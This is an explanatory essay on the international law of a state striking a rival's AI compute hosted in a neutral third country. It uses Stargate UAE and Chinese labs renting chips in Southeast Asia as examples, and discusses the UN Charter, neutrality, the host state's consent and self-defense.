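# Striking a rival's AI compute located in a neutral third country

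## A rival's AI compute on another country's soil

Compute means the chips, buildings and electric power used to train and run AI systems. The companies with the most capable models are American and Chinese, but some of the data centers they use are in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia and Thailand. In a serious conflict between two powers, one might attack compute that the other depends on in a country that may have no part in the fighting. Something close to this happened in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

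A strike on a rival's AI compute in a third country involves at least three states and usually several companies. The attacker is the state that strikes, and the rival is the state whose AI program it wants to stop or slow. The host state, or host, is the third country where the data center is located. The operator is the company that owns or runs the data center, and it may come from the host, the rival or another country. Much of the legal argument depends on which of these parties a strike hits, and that is hard to settle because a single site can belong to several of them at once.

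### Why compute goes abroad

Money, electricity and distance explain most of why AI compute is built in the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, points out that Gulf state funds will put $30–50 billion into a single gigawatt of compute, which no other class of investor does, and that the region has the cheapest and most abundant energy in the world. A user in South Asia can get a response from a Gulf data center in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts. The 99 AI data centers that the research institute Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts, and one gigawatt would power a mid-sized city such as San Diego.

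Europe also hosts foreign compute, on a smaller scale. In July 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced Stargate Norway, a site near the Arctic town of Narvik. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker planned to build it, with a first stage of 230 megawatts and OpenAI as an early customer. Norway belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, so a strike at Narvik would draw in many more states than a strike in the Gulf.

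### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

The best-known site of this kind is in Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. A week later, the American firms OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the Emirati AI company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that would be the campus's first phase.

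Little or none of Stargate UAE was running by late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November, put current capacity at zero and projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028. These dates are estimates based on a satellite image that was already a year old. At full size, the first phase would have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware.

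The Abu Dhabi site is Emirati territory no matter who owns the American chips housed there, just as the land under a foreign-owned car factory would be. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the government now expects to spread the later phases across the country.

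Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to supply the campus. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) estimates that at full capacity it could use as much electricity as a quarter of current Emirati demand. An attacker might find a substation or power plant easier to hit than the data halls. To the extent that the campus shares the national grid, such a strike would also cut power to Emirati homes and hospitals.

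G42 is constructing the building, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate what is inside, according to Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, so a strike on its property would be very close to a strike on Emirati state property.

Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati company, as the likely owner of the Nvidia chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI as the user. If that is right, the most expensive thing a missile would destroy there belongs to G42.

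The model belongs to OpenAI. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a company can keep copies in several countries. A strike on the site would therefore destroy chips and interrupt service without destroying the model. Americans would not be the only people affected. The partners advertise fast inference, or running finished models for users, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

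The last layer is legal, because Nvidia's best chips need American permission to go abroad. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the company developed the deal in close coordination with the US government. Washington can therefore slow the site's development by withholding licenses, though it owns no part of the site.

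If a state hostile to the United States attacked Stargate UAE, its strategic target would be American compute, but it would be hitting the UAE's land, electricity, buildings and probably chips.

### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have a different reason to go abroad. The United States restricts the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and the restriction also covers Chinese companies operating elsewhere. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs US export controls, confirmed that sellers need a license to supply a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. But in 2009, and again in 2014, the bureau said that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese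 lab that could not freely buy the chips for a data center in Malaysia could therefore rent time on another company's chips there.

Many Chinese companies have turned to computing power abroad. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (the title means that the risk for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute is rising) described them as training models abroad and running them at home. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the data center capacity under contract rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Not all of that is AI compute, and not all of it serves Chinese customers. Chinese firms have also built their own data centers in the region. Thailand this year approved a project of about $25 billion by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Chinese firms are building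 there partly to serve the local e-commerce business and partly because of the American chip ban.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote publicly that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had trained its model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American controls. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and that Beijing opposes turning technology and trade into political tools.

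On 19 November 2026 the United States closed most of the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a tiny part of a modern AI data center. Operators must count networked sites together. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their holder later puts them to such a use.

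Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The United States now also requires a license to send the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

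The effects came within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot warned that without overseas compute its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months, and Tencent considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Nvidia has paused server shipments to four of the Southeast Asian countries, an industry source told Yicai Global. Some operators there may now look for other customers, and others may install Chinese chips, which would give Washington less control over their sites.

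### Why a state might strike

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that if one great power approached an AI capable of giving it lasting dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. Their methods could escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally to physical attacks on the data centers. If every power expects sabotage, the paper argues, none will race to build such an AI. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that the AI powers are already in it.

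The physical part of the argument is fairly strong. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, data centers are sprawling and depend on exposed cooling units and generators that satellites can pick out. They must also be near good supplies of power and water, so their locations do not stay secret. Moonshot's warning suggests that losing foreign compute does slow a lab down.

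A strike would probably achieve little more than delay. The weights may survive elsewhere, and the largest cloud companies can move work between regions quickly. A government that controls the supply of chips can cause the same delay by refusing a license, as Washington has just done to Chinese labs. Beijing and Tehran cannot do this to Stargate UAE. If they wanted to slow an American program in the Gulf, their options would be diplomacy, pressure on the host, cyberattack and force.

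Deterrence is also harder to apply when the target is in a third country. Two AI powers that deter each other each accept some risk to their own territory for the sake of their own programs. The host has not accepted that risk, although a strike would kill people on its soil. The Lowy Institute commentary adds that data centers are usually near cities.

### Three bodies of law

The first relevant rules concern whether a state may use force at all. They come from the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, and firing a missile into a data center is a use of force under any interpretation. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs.

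In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. On this view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense. The difference hardly matters for a salvo that levels a data center campus, but it could matter a good deal for a single drone that burns a generator or a cyberattack that switches off the cooling for a day.

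The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states may fight. It is largely set out in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war. Its central rule is that attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data center with both civilian and military users can meet that test, as the UN Institute for Disarmament Research explains in *Clouds of war* (2026).

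The law of neutrality governs relations between the states that are parties to an armed conflict, called belligerents, and the states that stay out of it. It places duties on both groups, and governments wrote most of it down in conventions signed at The Hague in 1907. Cloud computing has created a new use for these rules, because a military can run its software on machines in countries that are not fighting. UNIDIR warns that a belligerent might feel compelled to hit such machines far from the battlefield, which could spread the war.

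Customary law supplements these treaties. Its rules form when states act in a certain way, believing that the law requires or permits it. Custom binds even the many states today that never joined the 1907 conventions. When a treaty's wording leaves a question open, such as how far self-defense reaches into a third country, lawyers look at what states have done and whether other states objected.

### At war already, or not

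The legal analysis of a strike depends on whether the attacker and the rival are already at war. If they are not, the attacker needs a justification under the UN Charter for using force at all. If they are, the main questions are whether the data center is a military objective and what the attacker owes the neutral host. The Charter still applies in wartime, because the attacker is not at war with the host. A peacetime attacker also has to consider the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, holds that the first use of armed force between two states starts an armed conflict, so that law would govern even the first missile. Some lawyers think an armed conflict requires more intense fighting.

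Three imagined cases bring out the differences.

In the peacetime case, a lab from the rival state is training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do, in a data center in the host country. The attacker fears what the rival will do with the finished model and destroys the data center before the training ends. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers the same situation, except that here the data center is in a third country. The attacker's main legal problem is that nobody has attacked it yet. The American account of Moonshot's training in Thailand describes a similar arrangement of host, tenant and chips, though Washington responded with export rules.

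In the civilian wartime case, the attacker and the rival are at war, and the data center in the host country serves only civilian customers, such as banks, shops, hospitals and chatbot users. The rival's economy profits from the data center, but its armed forces do not use it. The attacker could cite the existing war, but it would still have to show that the data center is a military objective.

In the military wartime case, the attacker and its rival are again at war, but the data center processes the rival's targeting or intelligence data. Soldiers at the front depend on it, and destroying it would weaken the rival's attacks. The attacker's claim that the data center is a military target is strongest in this case, but the host may still be neutral, having sent no troops and fired no weapons.

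Real sites will often be harder to classify than these. Commercial clouds run military and civilian work on the same machines, and the mix can change in an afternoon with no change in hardware. Satellite images can show the cooling units on the roof but not what the chips inside are computing, which is what distinguishes the two wartime cases.

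## What a strike does to the host state, and what the host's consent changes

A state that bombs a data center in Abu Dhabi or Johor may have no quarrel with the UAE or Malaysia, but the host is still legally a victim because the strike hits its territory. The host government can waive its own legal protection by consenting to the strike, but it can't waive anyone else's.

### Force against the host

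Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", and force otherwise inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Some lawyers think the quoted words limit the ban, so that a state breaks it by seizing land or trying to control another government, but not by destroying one building in a raid of a few minutes. *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983), a comment on the bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, cites the jurist Julius Stone for this argument. Stone thought that reading the article as a ban on all force except self-defense ignored those words.

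Most lawyers reject the narrow reading of the Charter's ban on force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence." Smaller states asked for that phrase at the 1945 drafting conference as an extra guarantee of their territory. The American delegate explained that the closing words, which also ban force "in any other manner" inconsistent with the UN's purposes, were there to leave no loopholes. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter.

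The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had heard a similar plea in the first dispute it decided. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, a strait that runs partly through Albanian waters. Britain said it would sweep the channel for mines, and Albania refused to allow this in its waters. The Royal Navy swept it anyway in November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers nearby, and cut 22 mines. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ (1949) had to decide whether the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty.

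Britain admitted that Albania had clearly objected. Its main defense was that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. It also pleaded self-help, and its counsel argued that Albania had lost neither territory nor independence. The judges unanimously found a violation. They called the supposed right to intervene "the manifestation of a policy of force". They said such a policy had led to serious abuses in the past, and that only the most powerful states could use the right. They accepted that Albania had completely failed in its duties after the explosions, but treated this only as an extenuating circumstance.

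In the Corfu Channel case, the British ships did not fire at Albania, and they left after two days. They were also clearing mines that endangered shipping, which is a better reason for entering another state's waters than an attacker is likely to have for bombing a data center. The judgment is limited as a precedent because the judges condemned the minesweeping as a violation of sovereignty without citing Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, so lawyers still disagree about whether they considered it an unlawful use of force or a lesser violation. There would be little room for that disagreement if a missile destroyed a building.

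Governments have also objected on a host's behalf when the host was plainly not the target. In April 1988 Israeli commandos killed Khalil al-Wazir, a leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, in Tunis. According to Pobije, Declercq and van Steenberghe, in *The Killing of Al Wazir by Israeli Commandos in Tunis*, some states described the raid as an attack on Tunisia's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and one called it a flagrant breach of Article 2(4). The Security Council adopted a resolution on the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

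An attacker might argue instead that its strike was too small to fall under Article 2(4). *The Meaning of "Force" and the Boundaries of the Jus ad Bellum* (2017) reports that scholars seem increasingly to accept a minimum level of gravity below which the article does not apply. The international mission that investigated the 2008 war in Georgia took a similar view. Such a threshold might exempt a few agents who slip into a server hall and pull out cables, but it is hard to see how it could exempt an attack with explosives. A cyberattack that stops the cooling for an afternoon is closer to the threshold.

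In peacetime, the attacker might admit the breach and plead necessity. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its Articles on State Responsibility, which courts and governments rely on although they are not a treaty. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the injured state. The peril must be objectively established, so a fear of what an unfinished model might one day do would probably not meet this test. The ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable.

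More basically, the Commission explains that the plea does not cover conduct that the rules on force already govern. No excuse on the Commission's list can justify breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it, and the ban on aggression is one of these norms. Even when an excuse succeeds, the Commission leaves open whether the state that acted must pay for the damage. It reasons that a state could otherwise shift the burden of defending its own interests onto an innocent third state.

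### When the strike starts a conflict

A salvo that destroys a campus and kills the people working there easily passes the scale-and-effects test for an armed attack, so the host may respond with force. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which the ICJ uses as a guide, lists bombardment of another state's territory as an act of aggression. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), between Iran and the United States, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

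Smaller strikes may be unlawful uses of force but fall short of armed attacks. *Plugging the Gap* (Zweifach, 2013) calls this a critically important gap in the Charter. Repeated small strikes might add up to an armed attack, but the ICJ has never set out how to count them.

The attacker may also argue that it was not aiming at the host. In Oil Platforms, the ICJ asked whether Iran had aimed specifically at the United States when a missile and mines damaged ships in the Gulf. But that missile was fired from too far away to be aimed at a particular ship, and the mines could hit any ship that passed. By contrast, an officer who enters the coordinates of a building in Johor is aiming at Malaysian territory, whatever the motive.

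An armed conflict can start with much less violence than an armed attack requires, and whether one exists depends on facts rather than declarations. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment in March 2026 "undeniably initiated" an international armed conflict between Iran and both the UAE and Bahrain, without addressing whether Iran was entitled to use force. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, such a conflict can begin even when one state attacks only another's civilian infrastructure and the victim never fires back.

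Even if the host wanted no part in the quarrel, a strike makes its air bases lawful targets under the law of armed conflict, although each new strike on them would still breach the UN Charter. The host may lawfully target the attacker's forces, and it must treat any pilot it shoots down and captures as a prisoner of war.

There is some doubt about whether a strike on foreign forces inside the host also creates a conflict with the host. According to Just Security, the Iranian attacks on American military facilities in the Gulf might have raised a separate question about a belligerent's rights against an enemy on neutral soil. If the attacker and the rival are already at war and the data center is military, the attacker could therefore argue that its conflict is only with the rival, particularly if the rival's own armed forces run the site. The Red Cross leans the other way, because it treats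 military operations on a state's territory without its consent as an intrusion on that state. The attacker's argument is weakest at a commercial site, where the strike also destroys the host's buildings and power supply.

### What the host can do about it

After an armed attack the host may defend itself, but its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must report to the Security Council. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the ICJ rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, saying that rebels were attacking it from there. It did not report the events to the Council at the time. Its high command had written of securing Uganda's "legitimate security interests", most of which concerned future dangers, and the Court found no proof that Congo's government was involved in the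 rebel attacks. The Court added that capturing airports and towns many hundreds of kilometers from the border did not seem proportionate.

A host has its strongest legal case for using force when it shoots down incoming drones. It can also justify hitting the launch site if it has good reason to expect more strikes. If the attacker has fired once and announced that it is finished, retaliation a week later looks like punishment, which the UN Charter does not permit. Few hosts would choose to exchange fire with the United States or China, even where the law allowed it.

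The host may ask allies to help. The ICJ held in Nicaragua v. United States that an ally may step in only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and requests help. How much this right helps the host depends on who its allies are and what they have promised. Under the Five Power Defence Arrangements, Britain, Australia and New Zealand have promised to consult with Malaysia and Singapore if either is attacked, but not to fight. The ally may also be the attacker. Thailand has a defense treaty with the United States, so if the United States destroyed chips that a Chinese lab was renting there, Thailand would have to look elsewhere for help.

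The host can take non-forcible countermeasures against any breach, even one that is not an armed attack. It may suspend obligations that it owes the attacker, for example under a trade or aviation treaty, until the attacker stops and makes amends. Under the International Law Commission's conditions, the host must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and aimed only at the attacker, and they must respect the inviolability of diplomats. These conditions do not apply to unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as cutting off diplomatic relations or imposing an embargo. But suspending trade can hurt the host more than the attacker, as it would if Malaysia suspended trade with China.

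The Security Council can demand an end to the strikes, impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The Council did adopt a resolution in 2026 on Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbors, but Iran has no veto. If a permanent member were the attacker, the host could turn to the General Assembly, which can condemn the strike but cannot issue binding orders. Even a favorable Council resolution may not bring compensation. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Council declared Iraq entitled to redress but did nothing to make Israel pay.

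The host can also claim reparation from the attacker, meaning repair of the damage, compensation or a formal acknowledgment of the wrong. Any other state may demand that the attacker stop, and may ask for reparation on the host's behalf, because the Commission counts the ban on aggression among the obligations that states owe to the international community as a whole.

To get a judgment, however, the host needs a court with jurisdiction over the attacker. Congo could sue Uganda because both had accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in advance (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005*, 2005). Neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction. Congo filed its case in June 1999, and the Court did not rule until 2005. It held that Uganda had violated the ban on force, but also found for Uganda on a counterclaim that Congo had breached its duties under the Vienna Convention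 on Diplomatic Relations (McGuinness, *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, 2006). The Court did not set the compensation until February 2022, when it awarded Congo $325 million in five yearly instalments (Ventura, *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, 2022). Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

In Corfu Channel, the ICJ declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, which was all Albania had requested. The same judgment held Albania responsible for the explosions, but Albania did not pay compensation. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, a judge and later president of the ICJ, recalled it as the only judgment he knew of that remained unsatisfied (*The Reminiscences of Zafrulla Khan*). He described the winning state's remedy as asking the Security Council to act, but a permanent member can veto that action. Albania and Britain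 did not settle the matter until the 1990s.

### Consent as a procedure

None of these claims arises if the host validly agreed to the strike. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act does not wrong a state that consented to it "to the extent that the act remains within the limits of that consent". One state cannot release another from a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression, but according to the International Law Commission, consent can be relevant to whether the norm has been broken at all. A state may, for instance, invite foreign troops onto its territory for a lawful purpose. An attacker that relies on consent has to prove it.

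The consent must come from someone with authority to speak for the state on that subject. The Commission distinguishes between agreeing to a search of an embassy and agreeing to a foreign military base. When Belgium sent troops to Congo in 1960, states argued over whether a regional authority could invite them or only the central government could. A similar argument could arise if the chief minister of Johor approved a strike but the federal government in Kuala Lumpur did not. A company's permission is not enough, because Article 20 concerns only the consent of states. This could matter in Abu Dhabi, where the man who controls G42 is also the national security adviser. The attacker would need to show that he had agreed as an official with authority to do so.

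The host can consent before or during the strike. If it accepts the strike afterwards, it waives its claim, which has much the same practical effect. But the attacker may not presume consent because the host would have agreed if asked.

The Commission's conditions don't require the host to announce its consent. Consent must be clearly established and actually expressed, but a private message from a head of government could meet that standard. In the best-known example, President Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen told an American general, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours," according to a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Secret consent is hard to prove. If the host publicly denies it, the attacker must either expose the host or let other governments treat the strike as unlawful. A president who consents secretly may also have bypassed a parliament whose approval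 the constitution requires, which gives opponents a reason to call the consent invalid.

Coercion invalidates consent, as do fraud, corruption and error. The Commission looks to the rules on treaties for guidance. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent to be bound has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative, a rule that *Coercion of a Representative of a State* discusses. The Convention also voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. So if the attacker tells the host that it will bomb the site with or without permission, any permission the host then gives is probably invalid.

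The conference that drafted the Vienna Convention rejected a proposal to add economic pressure to the grounds for voiding a treaty, and instead adopted a non-binding declaration against such pressure. If the United States refused export licenses for chips until a host agreed to a strike, the host's consent would probably still be valid, though many governments would resent how it was obtained.

Finally, the strike must stay within what the host agreed to. In the Commission's example, a state that lets commercial aircraft fly over its territory has not agreed to admit planes carrying troops. Similarly, the UAE's permission for American forces to use Al Dhafra Air Base does not allow them to bomb a data center elsewhere in the country. If a host let the attacker's engineers disable a cooling system and they failed, the attacker would need new permission for an airstrike. If the attacker promised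 to pay for a damaged substation and then refused, that would be a separate wrong, but it would not necessarily put the strike outside the host's consent.

### Taking consent back

Congo v. Uganda is the main authority on how consent ends. Laurent-Désiré Kabila, who took power in Congo in May 1997, allowed Ugandan troops into the east of the country to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol on border security. Relations then worsened, and on 28 July Kabila announced that Rwanda's military presence was over and that this marked the end of all foreign military presence in Congo, without mentioning Uganda. Uganda argued that he had meant only the Rwandans, and that Congo could not withdraw its consent without formally renouncing the protocol.

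The ICJ found Kabila's statement ambiguous but held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time without any particular procedure, because it had consented before it signed the protocol. Congo had withdrawn it at the latest by 8 August, the close of a summit at Victoria Falls where it had accused Uganda and Rwanda of invading it. The Court also held that the consent had only ever covered action against the rebels near the eastern border. Even if it had lasted much longer, it would not have covered Uganda's operations in the rest of the country.

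A host can withdraw its consent to strikes on a data center by publicly objecting. If an attacker has destroyed two buildings with the host's agreement and the foreign minister then denounces the operation, the attacker must stop before striking a third. The earlier strikes remain lawful toward the host.

A ceasefire does not restore a host's consent to foreign troops. In July 1999 Congo and Uganda were among the parties to the Lusaka Agreement, which set a calendar for foreign troops to withdraw and told them to stay in place until then. The Court rejected Uganda's argument that this gave it permission to remain, because Congo had accepted an orderly withdrawal without accepting that the troops' presence was legal. The one exception was a later agreement that expressly authorized Ugandan troops on the slopes of the Ruwenzori Mountains. So if an attacker's soldiers seized a campus and the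 host signed a truce that left them there for six months, the host could still claim that their presence was unlawful.

### What the rival can still complain of

Under Article 20, a state's consent removes the wrong only toward that state. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the customs union that Germany and Austria proposed in 1931. Germany owed the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles a duty to respect Austrian independence, and Austria's agreement could not have released it from that duty.

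The rival's legal claims depend on what it had at the site. In the peacetime case, its lab is probably a private company. Its government could demand compensation for the destroyed property and for any citizens killed, but lawyers disagree about whether violence against a company abroad counts as force against its home state. If the rival's soldiers were working in the building, the claim would be much stronger, because the 1974 definition of aggression includes attacks on another state's armed forces. The attacker would then need a separate justification for using force against the rival, and the host's consent would not provide one.

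In the two wartime cases, the host's consent settles most of the attacker's obligations to the host, but it does not make the data center a military objective. Destroying servers used only by banks and hospitals breaks the law of armed conflict even if the host invited the strike, and the people inside keep their protection regardless of their government's consent.

The host also takes on legal risk by consenting. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility for it, so if the strike is unlawful toward the rival, the rival can also hold the host responsible. Many states have also promised in investment treaties to protect foreign investors' property. A host that gave a foreign air force the coordinates of an investor's building would struggle to defend itself before an arbitration tribunal.

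### What the host can do without a strike

A host government that is willing to let someone bomb a data center can usually close it itself. The site needs electricity, water, permits and staff, and the host's officials and police can cut off all of them. On-site power plants and diesel generators would keep the machines running for a while after the grid disconnected them, but the host can also stop fuel deliveries. It can revoke the operator's license or seize the chips. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for the export or transit of American AI chips, which gives its customs service a reason to know where they are.

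A host that uses these powers generally has to pay compensation under investment treaties if it takes foreign property, and the rival may retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order within weeks.

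A data center's operator can sometimes end a customer's access faster than the host state can. According to Just Security, in 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from cloud services that the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Nobody had to enter the building, and other customers kept their service.

A shutdown has large advantages for the host over a consented strike. The host acts on its own authority, so no force is used between states. A shutdown also preserves the servers, which investigators can examine to find out what the rival was running. Its main disadvantage is speed, because a license hearing or a court challenge gives the rival's lab time to copy the model's weights to another country, whereas a missile strike comes without warning. But a sudden police raid and a power cut would achieve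 most of the surprise.

Agreeing to a strike makes more sense for a host government that has lost control of the site, for instance to the rival's armed guards, or that wants the rival to blame someone else. An attacker that never asked the host to shut the site down will find it hard to show that force was necessary. If the host refused such a request, the attacker could begin to argue that the host is unwilling or unable to act.

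### Data embassies

Some governments offer foreign customers a site that operates partly under the customer's own law. The model is a 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps copies of its state databases in a data center in Luxembourg. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states and companies run data centers under foreign law. A 2018 Bahraini law makes foreign cloud customers' data subject to the law of their home country.

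Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is on Luxembourg's territory, just as an ordinary embassy is on its host's. The host promises not to enter, which limits what its police may do there, but the land remains under its sovereignty. A missile that hit Estonia's servers would therefore be a use of force against Luxembourg. It could also wrong Estonia by destroying its government's property, so Luxembourg's consent alone would not be enough.

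A data embassy makes more difference to the host's own options. If the host has promised that the premises are inviolable, it cannot simply send in police to seize the chips, and may first have to end the agreement with whatever notice the text requires. It also may not be able to break the promise as a countermeasure, because the International Law Commission excludes countermeasures that impair diplomatic inviolability. Whether a data embassy has that protection depends on its agreement. Estonia's data embassy holds state records under a treaty between two governments. A private AI lab that chose American law for its servers in the Gulf would have a much weaker claim to be treated as a diplomatic mission.

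## Whether self-defense against the rival extends to the host's territory

An attacker that strikes without the host's consent will probably claim self-defense against the rival. Even if it shows that the rival has made an armed attack and that force is necessary and proportionate, it must still explain why it is entitled to fire a missile into a country that has not attacked anyone.

### Has the rival attacked, or is it about to?

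On the ordinary reading of the Charter, training a model is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States, the United States justified mining Nicaragua's ports and arming the contra rebels as defense of El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of supplying rebels. The International Court of Justice held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support may be an unlawful use of force or intervention, but is not an armed attack. A training run is further from an armed attack than an arms shipment, because nobody is using the model to hurt anyone yet. The Court also held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, so building even a very dangerous weapon is not an armed attack.

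The attacker could reply that an attack is imminent. In *Nicaragua*, the Court took no position on imminent attacks because neither side had raised them, and states disagree about whether Article 51 covers them. Those that think it does often start from the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show an instant and overwhelming need that left no time to deliberate. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) treats necessity, proportionality and immediacy, the conditions that lawyers trace to the Caroline, as part of Article 51 today. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, which leaves the attacker time to deliberate.

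Some lawyers would allow force earlier. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that a state facing armed groups should also weigh how probable and how large an attack would be, and whether it would get another chance to prevent it. Britain's attorney general endorsed those factors in 2017. A state that feared an AI capable of crippling its armed forces could cite the likely scale of an attack using it. It could also argue that its last chance to act comes before training ends, because afterwards the rival can copy the weights anywhere.

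Still, the striking state would need evidence that the rival's leaders meant to use the finished model in an armed attack fairly soon. Even under the broad theory, fear that the rival will become stronger is not enough. Labs save copies of a model during training, so a rival with a recent copy elsewhere could resume training on other chips.

The United States relied on a theory of this kind when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Gulf States and Iran*, by Redaelli and Bultrini, reports that Washington mainly claimed anticipatory self-defense against Iran's nuclear program, and that international lawyers strongly rejected this. Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, told Middle East Eye that Iran was not about to attack "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". An attacker worried about an unfinished AI model would have a harder case,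 because the finished model's effects are less certain than a nuclear weapon's.

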